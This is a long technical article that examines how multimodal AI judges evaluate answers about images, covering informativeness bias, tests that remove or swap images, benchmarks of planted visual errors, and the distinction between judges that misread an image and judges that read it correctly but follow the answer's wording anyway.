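When Zou and colleagues balanced the two groups by dropping pairs at random, the judges' accuracy did fall to around 55%. In general, overall accuracy equals accuracy on the first group minus the bias multiplied by the share of misleading pairs. The last three columns of the table show the accuracy five judges would have on different mixes of the same pairs, calculated with this formula. The bottom row is for a made-up judge that always picks the more informative answer.

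| Judge | First group | Misleading pairs | Bias (points) | Overall at 20% misleading | At 32% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 73.5% | 66.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 71.8% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 71.6% | 65.3% | 55.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 71.0% | 65.3% | 56.9% |
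| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 62.7% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| Always picks the more informative answer | 100% | 0% | 100 | 80.0% | 68.0% | 50.0% |

Which judge scores higher depends on the share of misleading pairs. GPT-4o is ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash when a fifth of the pairs are misleading and almost four points behind when half of them are. At the original 32%, the rule in the bottom row beats all five judges without using the images. This fits the study's finding that most judges lost only a few points of accuracy when the researchers withheld the image.

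Zou and colleagues argue that the balanced mix better reflects the judges' real performance, but this is true only if the answers a team needs to judge are also balanced. No single share of misleading pairs is correct for every team, and a team that doesn't know its own share is better off using the two separate accuracies than any average of them.

People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so judges have some justification for favouring detail. If a judge's reading of the image leads to the right verdict less than 68% of the time, it would score higher by ignoring the image and always choosing the more detailed answer. A large bias can therefore come from misreading images as well as from giving detail too much weight. Zou and colleagues think the second cause is the main one, but the individual cases in which judges contradict their own direct answers don't show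 how much of the 59 points each cause explains.

The launch results of Multimodal RewardBench hint at the same weakness. On open-ended requests, all eight judges were better at predicting which of two equally correct (or equally incorrect) answers people preferred than at telling a correct answer from an incorrect one. GPT-4o scored 69.0% on the first task and 62.6% on the second. But the two tasks use different pairs of answers, so the pairs in the second task may just be harder.

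### Detail is more than length

Detailed answers are usually longer, and text judges are known to favour longer answers. Zou and colleagues measured this length bias in the same way, as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. GPT-4o had a length bias of 32.9 points and an informativeness bias of 59.0. The gap between the two biases ranged from about 10 points for Phi-4-multimodal to 31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

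A larger bias could still be due to length, so the researchers also made the answers in each pair about equally long. GPT-4o lengthened the shorter answer by repeating or rewording its content, with strict instructions to add no information. The researchers then kept only the pairs whose answers were within five words of each other in length. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so about three quarters of it remained. LLaVA-1.6-34B's fell further, from 60.2 to 36.7.

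The padding may have kept these figures too high. In a misleading pair, the better answer is usually the shorter one, so it is the one that GPT-4o padded. A judge that penalizes repetition is then more likely to reject it. In the first group, the padding mostly worsens the answer that was already worse, which makes the judge's task easier. Both effects widen the measured gap. Pairs whose answers were originally the same length would be a cleaner test. The experiment does show that length explains part of the gap, and padding probably doesn't account for all of the remaining 44.6 points.

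Balancing answer lengths across a whole benchmark doesn't solve this. In VL-RewardBench, the preferred answers are on average about as long as the rejected ones, so always choosing the longer answer doesn't improve a judge's score. GPT-4o still had an informativeness bias of 58.6 points there.

### How grading criteria invite the bias

Of the five usual grading criteria, only accuracy requires the judge to check the answer against the image. If the judge skips that check, an invented detail counts in the answer's favour on most of the criteria.

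In one extreme case from the study, two answers describe a picture of a black cat lying on a black laptop, and one of them wrongly calls the laptop silver. Phi-4-multimodal preferred that answer and criticised the other for leaving out details such as "the silver color of the laptop". Yet when it described the picture itself, it said the laptop was black.

The criteria can't be the whole explanation, because the human annotators in the park-bench case used the same ones and still chose the honest answer. People apparently require an answer to be accurate before they give it credit for detail, while the judges let detail make up for inaccuracy. A prompt can tell the judge to compare detail only between equally accurate answers, though the judge may not follow that instruction. Zou and colleagues went further with BIRCH, a method in which the judge first corrects both answers against the image,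 but much of the bias remained.

### How solid the 59 points are

GPT-4o was one of the judges, and it also decided which answers were more informative. It may have rated an answer as more informative for the same reasons that it later preferred it, which would inflate its measured bias. Zou and colleagues checked the ratings by having people rate 100 pairs from each benchmark, again from the text alone. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's on 91% of the pairs from one benchmark and 94% from the other. Random mistakes in the remaining cases would shrink the measured gap between the two groups. The other judges also showed large biases on the same split, and LLaVA-1.6-34B's was slightly larger than GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's agreement with itself is unlikely to explain much of the bias.

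The human labels are a bigger worry, because the study takes them as correct. Suppose annotators chose the wrong answer in 10% of all pairs, regardless of which answer was more informative. Because the first group is about twice as large, more of its pairs would be wrongly placed in the misleading group than the reverse. About 23% of the misleading pairs would have wrong labels, compared with 4% of the first group, so a judge that never made a mistake would appear to have a bias of about 19 points.

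Annotators would have to be wrong on about a quarter of all pairs to produce 59 points in this way. That seems too many for errors alone, but some pairs probably have no clear winner, which would have the same effect. Annotators who like detail themselves would push the figure in the opposite direction, because they would mark some detailed wrong answers as better, and a judge that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

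Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before running their tests. Removing random errors should shrink the spurious part of the bias. But the same researchers proposed the hypothesis and made the corrections, some of which required judging how much precision is worth. In one VL-RewardBench pair, one answer says there are too many flags to count, and the other says there are 27. The original label favoured 27. The researchers thought the true number was clearly much higher and the vaguer answer was better. They were probably right, but a correction like this also tends to turn an ordinary pair into a misleading one. They give examples of the errors but don't say how many labels they changed, so the effect on the 59 points is unknown. Reporting results on both the original and corrected labels would show how large it is.

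All of this leaves the size of the bias uncertain, perhaps by tens of points. Its direction is much harder to dismiss because it was the same for every judge on both benchmarks.

The study's judges are also getting old. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most accurate of them on the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, but Zou and colleagues report only its overall accuracy, 67.6%, which is less than a point above Gemini 2.5 Flash's. With that total, it could be right on even 60% of the misleading pairs only if it scored about 71% on the first group, nine points below Flash, so it probably has much the same problem. We can't make a similar estimate for the reward models that lead the 2026 tables, because Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only overall and by task. They generated both answers of a pair with the same model wherever they could, so that writing style would not reveal the label, and this may have reduced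 the bias. But a judge can still reach 83.5% overall while failing on most of the pairs where the worse answer is the more detailed one, if such pairs are rare enough.

A team can run the split on its own judge using the pairs it already has. It should use a different model to rate informativeness and check a hundred of those ratings by hand. It should check the labels of the misleading pairs most carefully, because annotation errors are most common there.

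## Removing or swapping the image to see whether the judge uses it

A judge that prefers detailed wrong answers may have misread the image, or it may have paid no attention to it. To see whether the image affects the verdicts at all, a tester can change the image and keep everything else the same. The judge sees each item several times, with the same question, answers, answer order, prompt and settings:

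1. with its own image
2. with its own image again, to see how much the verdicts vary by themselves
3. with a blank image, or no image at all
4. with an image from an unrelated item

The expected result depends on the judging format. In single-answer scoring, an answer that states the total on a receipt should lose most of its points when the tester replaces the receipt with a black image or a photo of a dog. In pairwise comparison, the judge still has to choose one of the two answers, so the tester measures how much accuracy falls and how many verdicts change.

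This test is unsuitable for items whose right answer is an abstention, so they need a separate count. In the park-bench case, "the name is not visible" is also the right answer for a black image, so a judge that read images perfectly would give the same verdict with either image.

### How much accuracy falls without the image

Zou and colleagues ran the pairwise version, leaving the image out of the input entirely. Their measure is

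Image Reliance Score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

The table gives accuracies in per cent and Image Reliance Scores (IRS) in percentage points.

| Judge | *MLLM-as-a-Judge*: without image | With | IRS | VL-RewardBench: without image | With | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
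| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

Including the image gave GPT-4o a net gain of 77 correct verdicts out of 7,756 on the first benchmark and 40 out of 1,247 on the second. Two of the judges did slightly better on the first benchmark without the image. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges make almost no use of images.

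That conclusion is too strong, because the score is the share of verdicts the image corrects minus the share it makes wrong. If the image corrects 15 verdicts in every 100 and makes 14 wrong, the Image Reliance Score is one point, although the image changed 29 verdicts. With that many changes, sampling error alone would give the score a margin of about ±1.2 points on the larger benchmark and ±3 points on the smaller one. The two negative scores are therefore not evidence that images do harm.

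The study's other results suggest that opposite effects do cancel out. Image Reliance Scores were higher on the misleading pairs, where the worse answer is the more detailed one, than on the rest. Removing the image also increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. By definition, this increase equals the difference between the two groups' Image Reliance Scores. Suppose a judge had a difference of 18.6 points and an overall score of 2 on a benchmark where 32% of the pairs are misleading. The image would then have raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs by about 14.6 points and lowered it on the others by about 4. This judge clearly uses the image, but a tester would see this only by calculating the score for each group separately.

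A low Image Reliance Score can also mean that the judge can infer the label from the wording of the answers, as it often can from the level of detail in the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs. But this fully explains a low score only when the judge is accurate. A judge that scored 95% both with and without the image would have few errors left for the image to correct. GPT-4o got about 2,600 pairs wrong with the image. Some of those labels may be debatable, but the image should have helped with many of the rest. The score doesn't show whether GPT-4o failed to use the image in those cases, misread it, or noticed the error and preferred the detailed answer anyway.

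Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, criticise the measure for similar reasons. It subtracts one accuracy from another without tracking individual verdicts, and it requires correct labels. Counting changed verdicts avoids both problems, provided the tester subtracts the changes that occur when the judge gets the same image twice.

### Nine changes to the input, and two ways to score them

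*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) introduces a benchmark for tests of this kind. Its 1,804 samples use images from 29 existing datasets, and judges score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three questions for each image, and 12 human reviewers picked the best one, rejecting any that could be answered without the image. Three other models supplied the answers to be judged. Each sample then undergoes one of nine changes, with about 200 samples per change.

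The score should fall for five of the changes, because something essential is missing or wrong, and stay the same for the other four. Lee and colleagues tested 26 models. They ran four of these both with and without thinking (a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers), which makes 30 judges. The table's last column gives the average over all 30, where 1 is ideal.

| Change to the input | The score should | Measure | Average |
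|---|---|---|---|
| Black image in place of the real one | fall | Bias-Deviation | 0.287 |
| Question removed | fall | Bias-Deviation | 0.317 |
| Black image and question removed | fall | Bias-Deviation | 0.547 |
| Question from an unrelated sample | fall | Bias-Deviation | 0.976 |
| Image from an unrelated sample | fall | Bias-Deviation | 0.516 |
| Description of the image added to the question | stay the same | Bias-Conformity | 0.856 |
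| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | stay the same | Bias-Conformity | 0.905 |
| Image rotated, recoloured, compressed and so on | stay the same | Bias-Conformity | 0.835 |
| Question or keywords written onto the image | stay the same | Bias-Conformity | 0.874 |

Let y be the score before the change and ŷ the score after it. For one sample,

Bias-Deviation = max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Bias-Conformity = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

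and the reported figures are averages over samples. Bias-Deviation is the fall as a share of the largest possible fall, and it leaves out samples that scored 1 to begin with. Bias-Conformity starts at 1 and loses the size of the movement, up or down, as a share of the largest possible movement.

Suppose an answer's score falls from 9 to 7, losing 2 of the 8 points it could lose. Bias-Deviation is then 2/8 = 0.25, and Bias-Conformity is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A Bias-Deviation of 0.25 is poor if the image was blacked out, because the judge still gives 7 out of 10 to an answer it can't check. A Bias-Conformity of 0.75 is also rather poor if the image was only rotated, because the score shouldn't have changed.

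Bias-Deviation counts a fall from 2 to 1 as a full 1.0, the same as a fall from 10 to 1, so a judge that gives many low scores can reach a high figure through small changes. An average of 0.25 could mean that every answer lost a quarter of its points, or that a quarter of the answers fell to 1 and the rest didn't change. Because only falls count, random variation alone produces a positive figure. If a judge first gives an answer 9, and on later runs gives it 8 half of the time and 10 the other half, its Bias-Deviation is about 0.06 even though the image hasn't changed. The procedure therefore needs a second run with the original image.

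### Black images and unrelated images

The spread between judges is very wide.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking | 0.391 | 0.634 | 0.993 |
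| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no thinking | 0.113 | 0.585 | 0.978 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 |

GPT-5.1 had a Bias-Deviation of 0.192, which means an answer it first scored 9 would still score about 7.5 on average after the image was blacked out. GPT-4.1 mini's figure is so low that it could be mostly noise. Blacking out the images lowered its scores by only 5% of the largest possible fall, while rotating, recolouring or compressing them moved its scores by 11% of the largest possible movement, counting both rises and falls.

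The last column rules out the explanation that some judges simply avoid low scores. When the question came from an unrelated sample, GPT-5.1 gave every answer the minimum score, so it checks answers against the question much more strictly than against the image.

All but one of the 30 judges had a higher Bias-Deviation for an unrelated image than for a black one. Claude Opus 4.5 without thinking took away nearly all the points when the image was unrelated, but only about half when it was black. A judge like this can evidently use images and notice contradictions, but it also accepts claims that nothing contradicts. This weakness matters when a photo is blurred or evidence is missing for some other reason.

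A judge may give a high score even when it detects that the image is wrong. In one sample, the question required adding up figures from a 1970s financial report about a hunger programme in Missouri and comparing them with the stated total. The figures appeared only in the report, which Lee and colleagues replaced with a picture of elephants. The judge described the picture as unrelated, but wrote that the report's absence didn't affect the task and gave a favourable verdict because the answer's arithmetic was consistent.

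Thinking helped most with black images. It raised the Bias-Deviation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.113 to 0.391, of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.539 to 0.680 and of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.445 to 0.556. The gain for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.278 to 0.291, is too small to be meaningful with 205 samples. Thinking had a smaller effect with unrelated images, and Opus and Haiku did slightly worse with it. Among open models, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.177 with black images, compared with 0.336 for the ordinary version, but the two were trained separately, so thinking may not be the cause. GPT-5.1 and o3 scored below 0.3 despite running at high reasoning effort.

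Larger models aren't reliably better either. LLaVA-Critic 72B did worse than the 7B version with both black images (0.147) and unrelated ones (0.250), although its scores were steadier under harmless changes. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so a team should run the test on the model it plans to use.

### Whether a black image is a fair test

Users rarely submit black images, so a judge may reasonably treat one as a failed upload. It might then score the answer on its wording, assuming that the model that wrote it saw the actual picture. Lee and colleagues tried several variations that bear on this, using GPT-5 mini, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-Critic 7B.

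In one test, the judges could reply "N/A" if they couldn't evaluate the answer. When both the question and the image were missing, GPT-5 mini used this option 87% of the time and Qwen3-VL 96% of the time. When only the image was blacked out, GPT-5 mini used it 9% of the time, Qwen3-VL 16% and LLaVA-Critic 5%. Even if each of these abstentions counted as a fall to the minimum score, the three judges' Bias-Deviation for black images would be only about 0.19 to 0.30. Forcing the judges to give a number therefore doesn't fully explain the low figures in the main test.

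A blank image doesn't seem to affect scores much by itself. When the researchers added one to questions that needed no image, scores moved by only 3% to 5% of the largest possible change.

Instructions made more difference. A prompt that had the judge write a rubric, inspect the question, image and answer in turn, and then combine its findings raised GPT-5 mini's Bias-Deviation for black images from 0.111 to 0.372, and LLaVA-Critic's from 0.238 to 0.453. But GPT-5 mini's figure for unrelated questions fell from 0.995 to 0.852, and both judges' scores moved more under harmless changes. Because blank-image results depend on the prompt as well as the judge, a team should test with the prompt it will use. The prompt should also state what to do when the image is missing, since otherwise the judge may follow a different rule from the one the tester intended.

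The human reviewers left in some questions that can be answered from the text alone. One sample shows a warehouse and asks whether a logistics building's facade is more likely to be textured brick or smooth metal panelling. The answer picks metal, partly because warehouses typically use it. A judge that gives this answer a high score without seeing the image is relying on general knowledge and is probably right. Such samples lower the Bias-Deviation of judges that have done little wrong. A tester can filter them out by asking a model the questions without the images and removing those it answers correctly more often than chance.

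Khanbayov and Kurban object that a blank image tests whether the judge responds to the presence of a picture, rather than to what the picture shows. In their experiment, four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was unrelated. Four open models changed 24% with a blank image and 41% with an unrelated one. The proprietary result also contradicts the pattern in MM-JudgeBias, though the two studies used different items, and Khanbayov and Kurban counted changed verdicts while MM-JudgeBias measured lost points.

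The objection is sound for the blank image, but the figure for the unrelated image is more reassuring than they suggest. Both the original and the unrelated image are real pictures, so a difference in verdicts has to come from their content or from noise. Re-encoding the image, which leaves its content intact, changed 3.8% of verdicts on average across all nine judges in the experiment, well below the 57% that changed with the unrelated image. Judges elsewhere clearly get some usable information from the image too. Blank images made it harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation type that Cai and colleagues tested.

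### Using the image is different from reading it correctly

A judge can do well on these tests by using the image, even if its verdicts are wrong. A judge that inspected every image carefully but always returned the opposite of the right verdict would do very well on a count of changed verdicts. A real judge might consistently misread a chart, reward answers that match its misreading, and lower its scores when the chart is blacked out. Its Bias-Deviation would also be high, because the formula compares the judge's scores only with one another, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

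Replacing the whole image is also a crude change. A judge that notices elephants where a financial report should be may still miss a wrong digit in the report. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore edited the images so that a false claim became true. Suppose a chart shows a bar at 40, and an answer's reasoning says 60. The judge should reject it. If the bar is redrawn at 60, the judge should accept the same text. Their score is

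Verdict Grounding Score = share of verdicts that change after such an edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding

A judge that never uses the image scores 0, and the best possible score is 1. Average scores over four datasets ranged from −0.01 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (tested in August 2026). GPT-4o scored 0.43.

A judge with a low score may have ignored the image, or it may have used the image but missed the edit. Llama 3.2 Vision changed none of its verdicts on the 22 edited items from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Yet when given the original images, it scored the correct reasoning above a copy with one visual error all 22 times. A judge that couldn't see the image would do this about half the time at best, so Llama was using the image. The edit test missed this partly because it recorded only accept or reject, and on this dataset the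 cut-off hid changes in the underlying scores, so testers should keep the full scores.

Khanbayov and Kurban found six such false alarms among 36 combinations of judge and dataset. They counted a combination as a false alarm if its grounding score was below 0.20 but the judge spotted the error on the original image more than half the time. The weaker cases are less certain than the Llama one, because a detection rate slightly above one half proves little in samples this small. When they ran five open judges without images, one still preferred the correct reasoning 64% of the time on one dataset, which is consistent with chance.

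The edits also need checking. People confirmed all 100 edits they inspected from the two main datasets, but on a fifth dataset only 70% of the edits were valid after seven rounds of fixes, and the researchers dropped that dataset. Testing whether the judge can spot an error in the text beside the original image avoids this checking and uses the kind of image the judge will be given in practice. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend always reporting that detection rate alongside any score based on edited images.

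## Planting small visual errors in good answers to see whether the judge notices

To measure the detection rate that Khanbayov and Kurban recommend, a tester takes a correct answer and changes one visual fact in it, such as a colour, a count or a position, leaving the image and the rest of the wording alone. The judge then scores both versions. Because the texts are otherwise the same, the judge can't tell them apart by length, tone or amount of detail. If the score doesn't fall, the judge has missed the planted error.

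In April 2026, Khan and colleagues released FOCUS, a benchmark built this way. They took 600 questions about images from seven existing benchmarks and had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them. The same model then rewrote each answer to include a particular kind of error. One rewrite changed the strawberries on a table to raspberries, and another changed a cupcake's rainbow sprinkles to chocolate ones.

The researchers also tested judges of generated images, which have to compare a picture with the prompt that produced it. For 750 prompts, an image model generated a good picture and then edited an error into it, such as a shadow that points towards the light.

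People reviewed every change. They kept errors that were subtle but meaningful, rejected obvious or nonsensical ones, and grouped separately the changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as paraphrases. The benchmark has 4,089 altered answers and images. Of these, 3,097 contain errors of 39 kinds, and the other 992 are harmless changes, which the paper counts as a 40th kind.

### Errors missed in each judging format

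The definition of a miss depends on the scoring format. In single-answer scoring, the judge misses an error if it gives the altered answer the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, it misses the error if it does not pick the original as the only winner. In reference-guided scoring, the original serves as the reference, and the judge misses the error if it gives the altered answer a perfect score.

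The table gives the percentage of errors each judge missed. "With axes" means the judge gave separate scores or verdicts for qualities such as visual grounding, clarity and completeness.

| Material | Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | Single-answer | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| | Single-answer, with axes | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
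| | Pairwise | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| | Pairwise, with axes | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| | Reference-guided | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| Generated images | Single-answer | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| | Single-answer, with axes | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| | Pairwise | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| | Pairwise, with axes | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| | Reference-guided | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

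Pairwise comparison with axes had the lowest miss rate for every judge except GPT-5.4, which did equally well without axes when judging answers. A general grading rubric was less useful than axes. Adding a rubric to the plain single-answer prompt raised Claude's miss rate on answers from 41.6% to 47.6%.

When judges scored single answers, they had most trouble with wrong objects, attributes and positions, and with errors of interpretation, such as calling a kimono a sari. They missed far fewer of both kinds when they compared answers in pairs. In generated images, violations of physics or common sense were the hardest to catch in both single scoring and paired comparison, and incoherent scenes, such as a half-finished background, were the easiest. Judges with a reference image had particular trouble with garbled text, such as a misspelt shop sign.

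Gemini missed the fewest errors in pairwise comparison, but it may have had an advantage because it also wrote the answers and the errors. Claude did worst in plain pairwise comparison and best in single-answer scoring with axes. A team therefore can't assume that the best judge in one format will be best in another.

### Harmless changes move the scores almost as often

A changed score is weak evidence that the judge noticed an error, because the score might have changed anyway. The harmless changes in FOCUS help check how often this happens. The next table shows how often single-answer scores changed for answers about images, calculated from the published rates of unchanged scores.

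| Judge | Plain prompt: after an error | After a harmless change | With axes: after an error | After a harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.4% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 57.5% |

Under the plain prompt, Claude's score changed after 58% of the errors and 57% of the harmless changes. Many of the errors counted as caught may therefore be cases where any rewording would have changed the score. The judges may still be better than these figures suggest, because the measure ignores whether the score rose or fell. If errors mostly lower the score while harmless changes raise it as often as they lower it, the judge is responding to the errors. A tester should record the average drop in score after each type of change.

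The same problem makes axes look more helpful than they are. With axes, a judge misses an error only if every relevant score stays the same, so each extra axis adds another chance for a score to change. If three independent scores each had a 20% chance of changing for no good reason, at least one would change 49% of the time. GPT-5.4's miss rate fell by 16 points when the researchers added axes, but its scores also became much less stable under harmless changes. With axes, its scores changed about as often after harmless changes as after planted errors.

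Pairwise judges also overreact to harmless changes. In the plain pairwise test on answers, such changes left the verdict unaffected in only 13% to 18% of pairs. Khan and colleagues suggest that judges tend to pick a winner even when both answers are equally good. Anyone who uses the verdicts as preference labels will therefore record many unjustified preferences. The published rates don't show which answer won. If the original usually won, the judges may have been responding to traces of editing, which could also explain some of their success with real errors.

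### Why pairwise comparison may look better than it is

When two answers are nearly identical, the difference between them shows the judge what to check. If one mentions strawberries and the other raspberries, the judge only has to check the fruit. In single-answer scoring, it has to check every claim without knowing which one might be false. This is probably an advantage of pairwise comparison, but it will be smaller when two different models write the answers, because those answers usually differ in many ways. GPT-4o's 59-point informativeness bias, for example, came from pairwise comparisons of ordinary answers.

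Reference-guided scoring has a similar advantage in this test, because the reference is the same answer before the error was planted. So Khan and colleagues generated new references with different wording. With these, Gemini's miss rate on answers rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%, so the judges had relied partly on the matching text.

With new reference images, the miss rates fell instead, from 21.7% to 16.5% for Gemini and from 27.8% to 17.3% for Qwen. The researchers take this as a sign that judges benefit from varied references, but the judges may not be noticing more errors. A miss in this format means a perfect score, and a picture that looks different from its reference is less likely to get one, whether or not the judge has seen the error.

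I would still start with pairwise comparison when the aim is to catch small factual errors.

 Its margin over single-answer scoring on a team's own material could be much smaller than in the table, however.

### More reasoning, and errors named but not punished

Khan and colleagues ran the main tests at the highest reasoning setting. They then repeated the best single-answer and pairwise prompts at low, medium and high settings. More reasoning helped when judges scored single answers about images. For single generated images, the medium setting worked best and the high one did badly. In pairwise comparison, more reasoning generally made judges worse at evaluating both answers about images and generated images.

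The researchers could not see the models' reasoning, so they could only speculate about the cause. *MJ1* offers one possible explanation, that after writing a long text, a judge pays much less attention to the image when it reaches its score. That would fit the pairwise results, but not the improvement in single-answer scoring. Writing out the reasoning also helped most judges notice black images, though that is easier than checking a small detail such as the sprinkles on a cupcake.

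Judges sometimes describe an error in their justification but leave the score unchanged. To count such cases, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the Gemini judge's justifications identified any mistake. This recovered only a few of the missed errors, more of them in single-answer scoring than in pairwise comparison. Even this count may be slightly too high, because it would include justifications that mentioned a mistake other than the planted one.

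A team can therefore catch a few more errors by reading the judge's justifications, but most of the missed errors don't appear there either. The judge may still have been able to see them.

### Reading the image correctly and following the answer anyway

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues asked the judge the visual question without giving it an answer to evaluate, then compared its reply with its verdict.

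They use the term perceptual judgment bias for a judge's failure to mark down an answer whose visual claims contradict the image. For a correct answer and a visually wrong answer to the same question, the judge makes such an error when

score(wrong answer) ≥ score(correct answer)

so a tie also counts. The researchers distinguish two failure modes. In insufficient perceptual capability, the judge misreads the image and rewards an answer that is also wrong about it. In response anchoring, the judge can read the image correctly but follows the answer's description instead.

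To measure the two, Park and colleagues took material from the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark and paired correct answers with copies whose only errors were visual. Whenever the judge got a pair wrong, they checked its reply to the direct question. They counted a wrong reply as a failure of perception and a right one as response anchoring. The table gives percentages of all pairs, and these percentages don't add up exactly because of rounding.

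| Outcome | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flex-Judge-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| Perception failure | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Response anchoring | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| All errors | 30.5% | 23.5% |

Response anchoring accounts for 54% of the errors made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and 60% of those made by Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a judge trained on text-only examples of reasoning. The park-bench verdict was one case of a judge contradicting its own reading of an image, and these figures suggest that such cases are common, at least in small models. They also suggest that better vision alone would leave more than half of the errors in place.

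In their conference slides, the researchers call anchoring a more significant problem than poor perception. For Qwen, that conclusion depends on a gap of only 2.4 points, and a judge that answers a direct question correctly may have guessed without perceiving the relevant detail. If lucky guesses made up 1.2 points of Qwen's anchoring errors, the two causes would be equally common.

The judge may also read the image less accurately while it is judging. A short question directs it to one detail, whereas a judging prompt adds one or two long answers and a list of criteria. If attention to the image fades as the text gets longer, as *MJ1* claims, some of the anchoring errors are failures of perception that occur only during judging. The remedy would then be to make the judge re-examine the image rather than give more weight to what it has already extracted from it.

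We also can't infer much from the split about how much a correct reading helps unless we know how often the judge answered the direct question correctly. If Qwen did so for 80% of the pairs, the published split implies that it misjudged about 20% of the pairs it read correctly and 70% of the others, so reading the image correctly helped a great deal. If it did so for only 54%, the same split implies that it misjudged about 30% of both groups, so reading the image correctly made no difference to its verdicts.

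*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a design that would help here, although it studies models that describe images rather than judge answers. The researchers ask a model how many objects an image contains and keep only the images it counts correctly. They then put a wrong number in the prompt and record whether the model adopts it. A tester could likewise ask a judge about the exact fact to be altered, ask again in different words to weed out guesses, and keep only the items the judge gets right every time. The share of those items that the judge misjudges once the error is planted would measure anchoring much more directly.

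### Errors that also break the reasoning

Park and colleagues also compared purely visual errors with compound errors, in which the reasoning is also wrong. Suppose a photo shows three dogs and two cats, and the question is how many animals there are.

- Correct answer: "There are three dogs and two cats, so there are five animals."
- Visual error only: "There are four dogs and two cats, so there are six animals."
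- Compound error: "There are four dogs and two cats, so there are seven animals."

A judge can reject the last answer without looking at the photo, because four plus two isn't seven, but it has to count the dogs to reject the second. The untrained judges in the study picked the correct answer over one with a compound error more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10% when the error was purely visual.

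A test full of compound errors can therefore make a judge's vision look much better than it is. A judge that can't see images but spots every mistake in reasoning would get all of the compound errors right and half of the purely visual ones by guessing. On an even mix of the two, it would score 75%, higher than the 69.5% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored on purely visual errors.

FOCUS has some of this problem too. Of its 1,253 errors in answers about images, 184 are logical inconsistencies, steps in the wrong order or confused causes, such as wet ground causing rain. A judge can often catch these from the text alone. Another 174 only remove detail, for example by changing "a Tesla" to "a vehicle". These answers are less informative but not false, so a judge that simply rewards detail will mark them down. The two groups make up more than a quarter of the errors, and a tester who wants to measure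 vision should report them separately.

It also helps to test the judge on the planted errors once without the images. If it still picks the original answer much more than half the time, it is finding the errors through the wording. The reward model that learned POVID's labels without any images shows how strong such clues can be in altered answers.

### Planted errors are easier to catch than real ones

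Models make it easy to plant errors. Park and colleagues cite evidence that multimodal models are better at writing subtle visual errors than at detecting them. Their method for producing altered answers, which they also used to build a training set, relies on automatic checks, discarding any answer whose final result still matches the known correct one. This confirms that the altered answer is wrong, but not that the model changed only the visual facts and left the reasoning sound.

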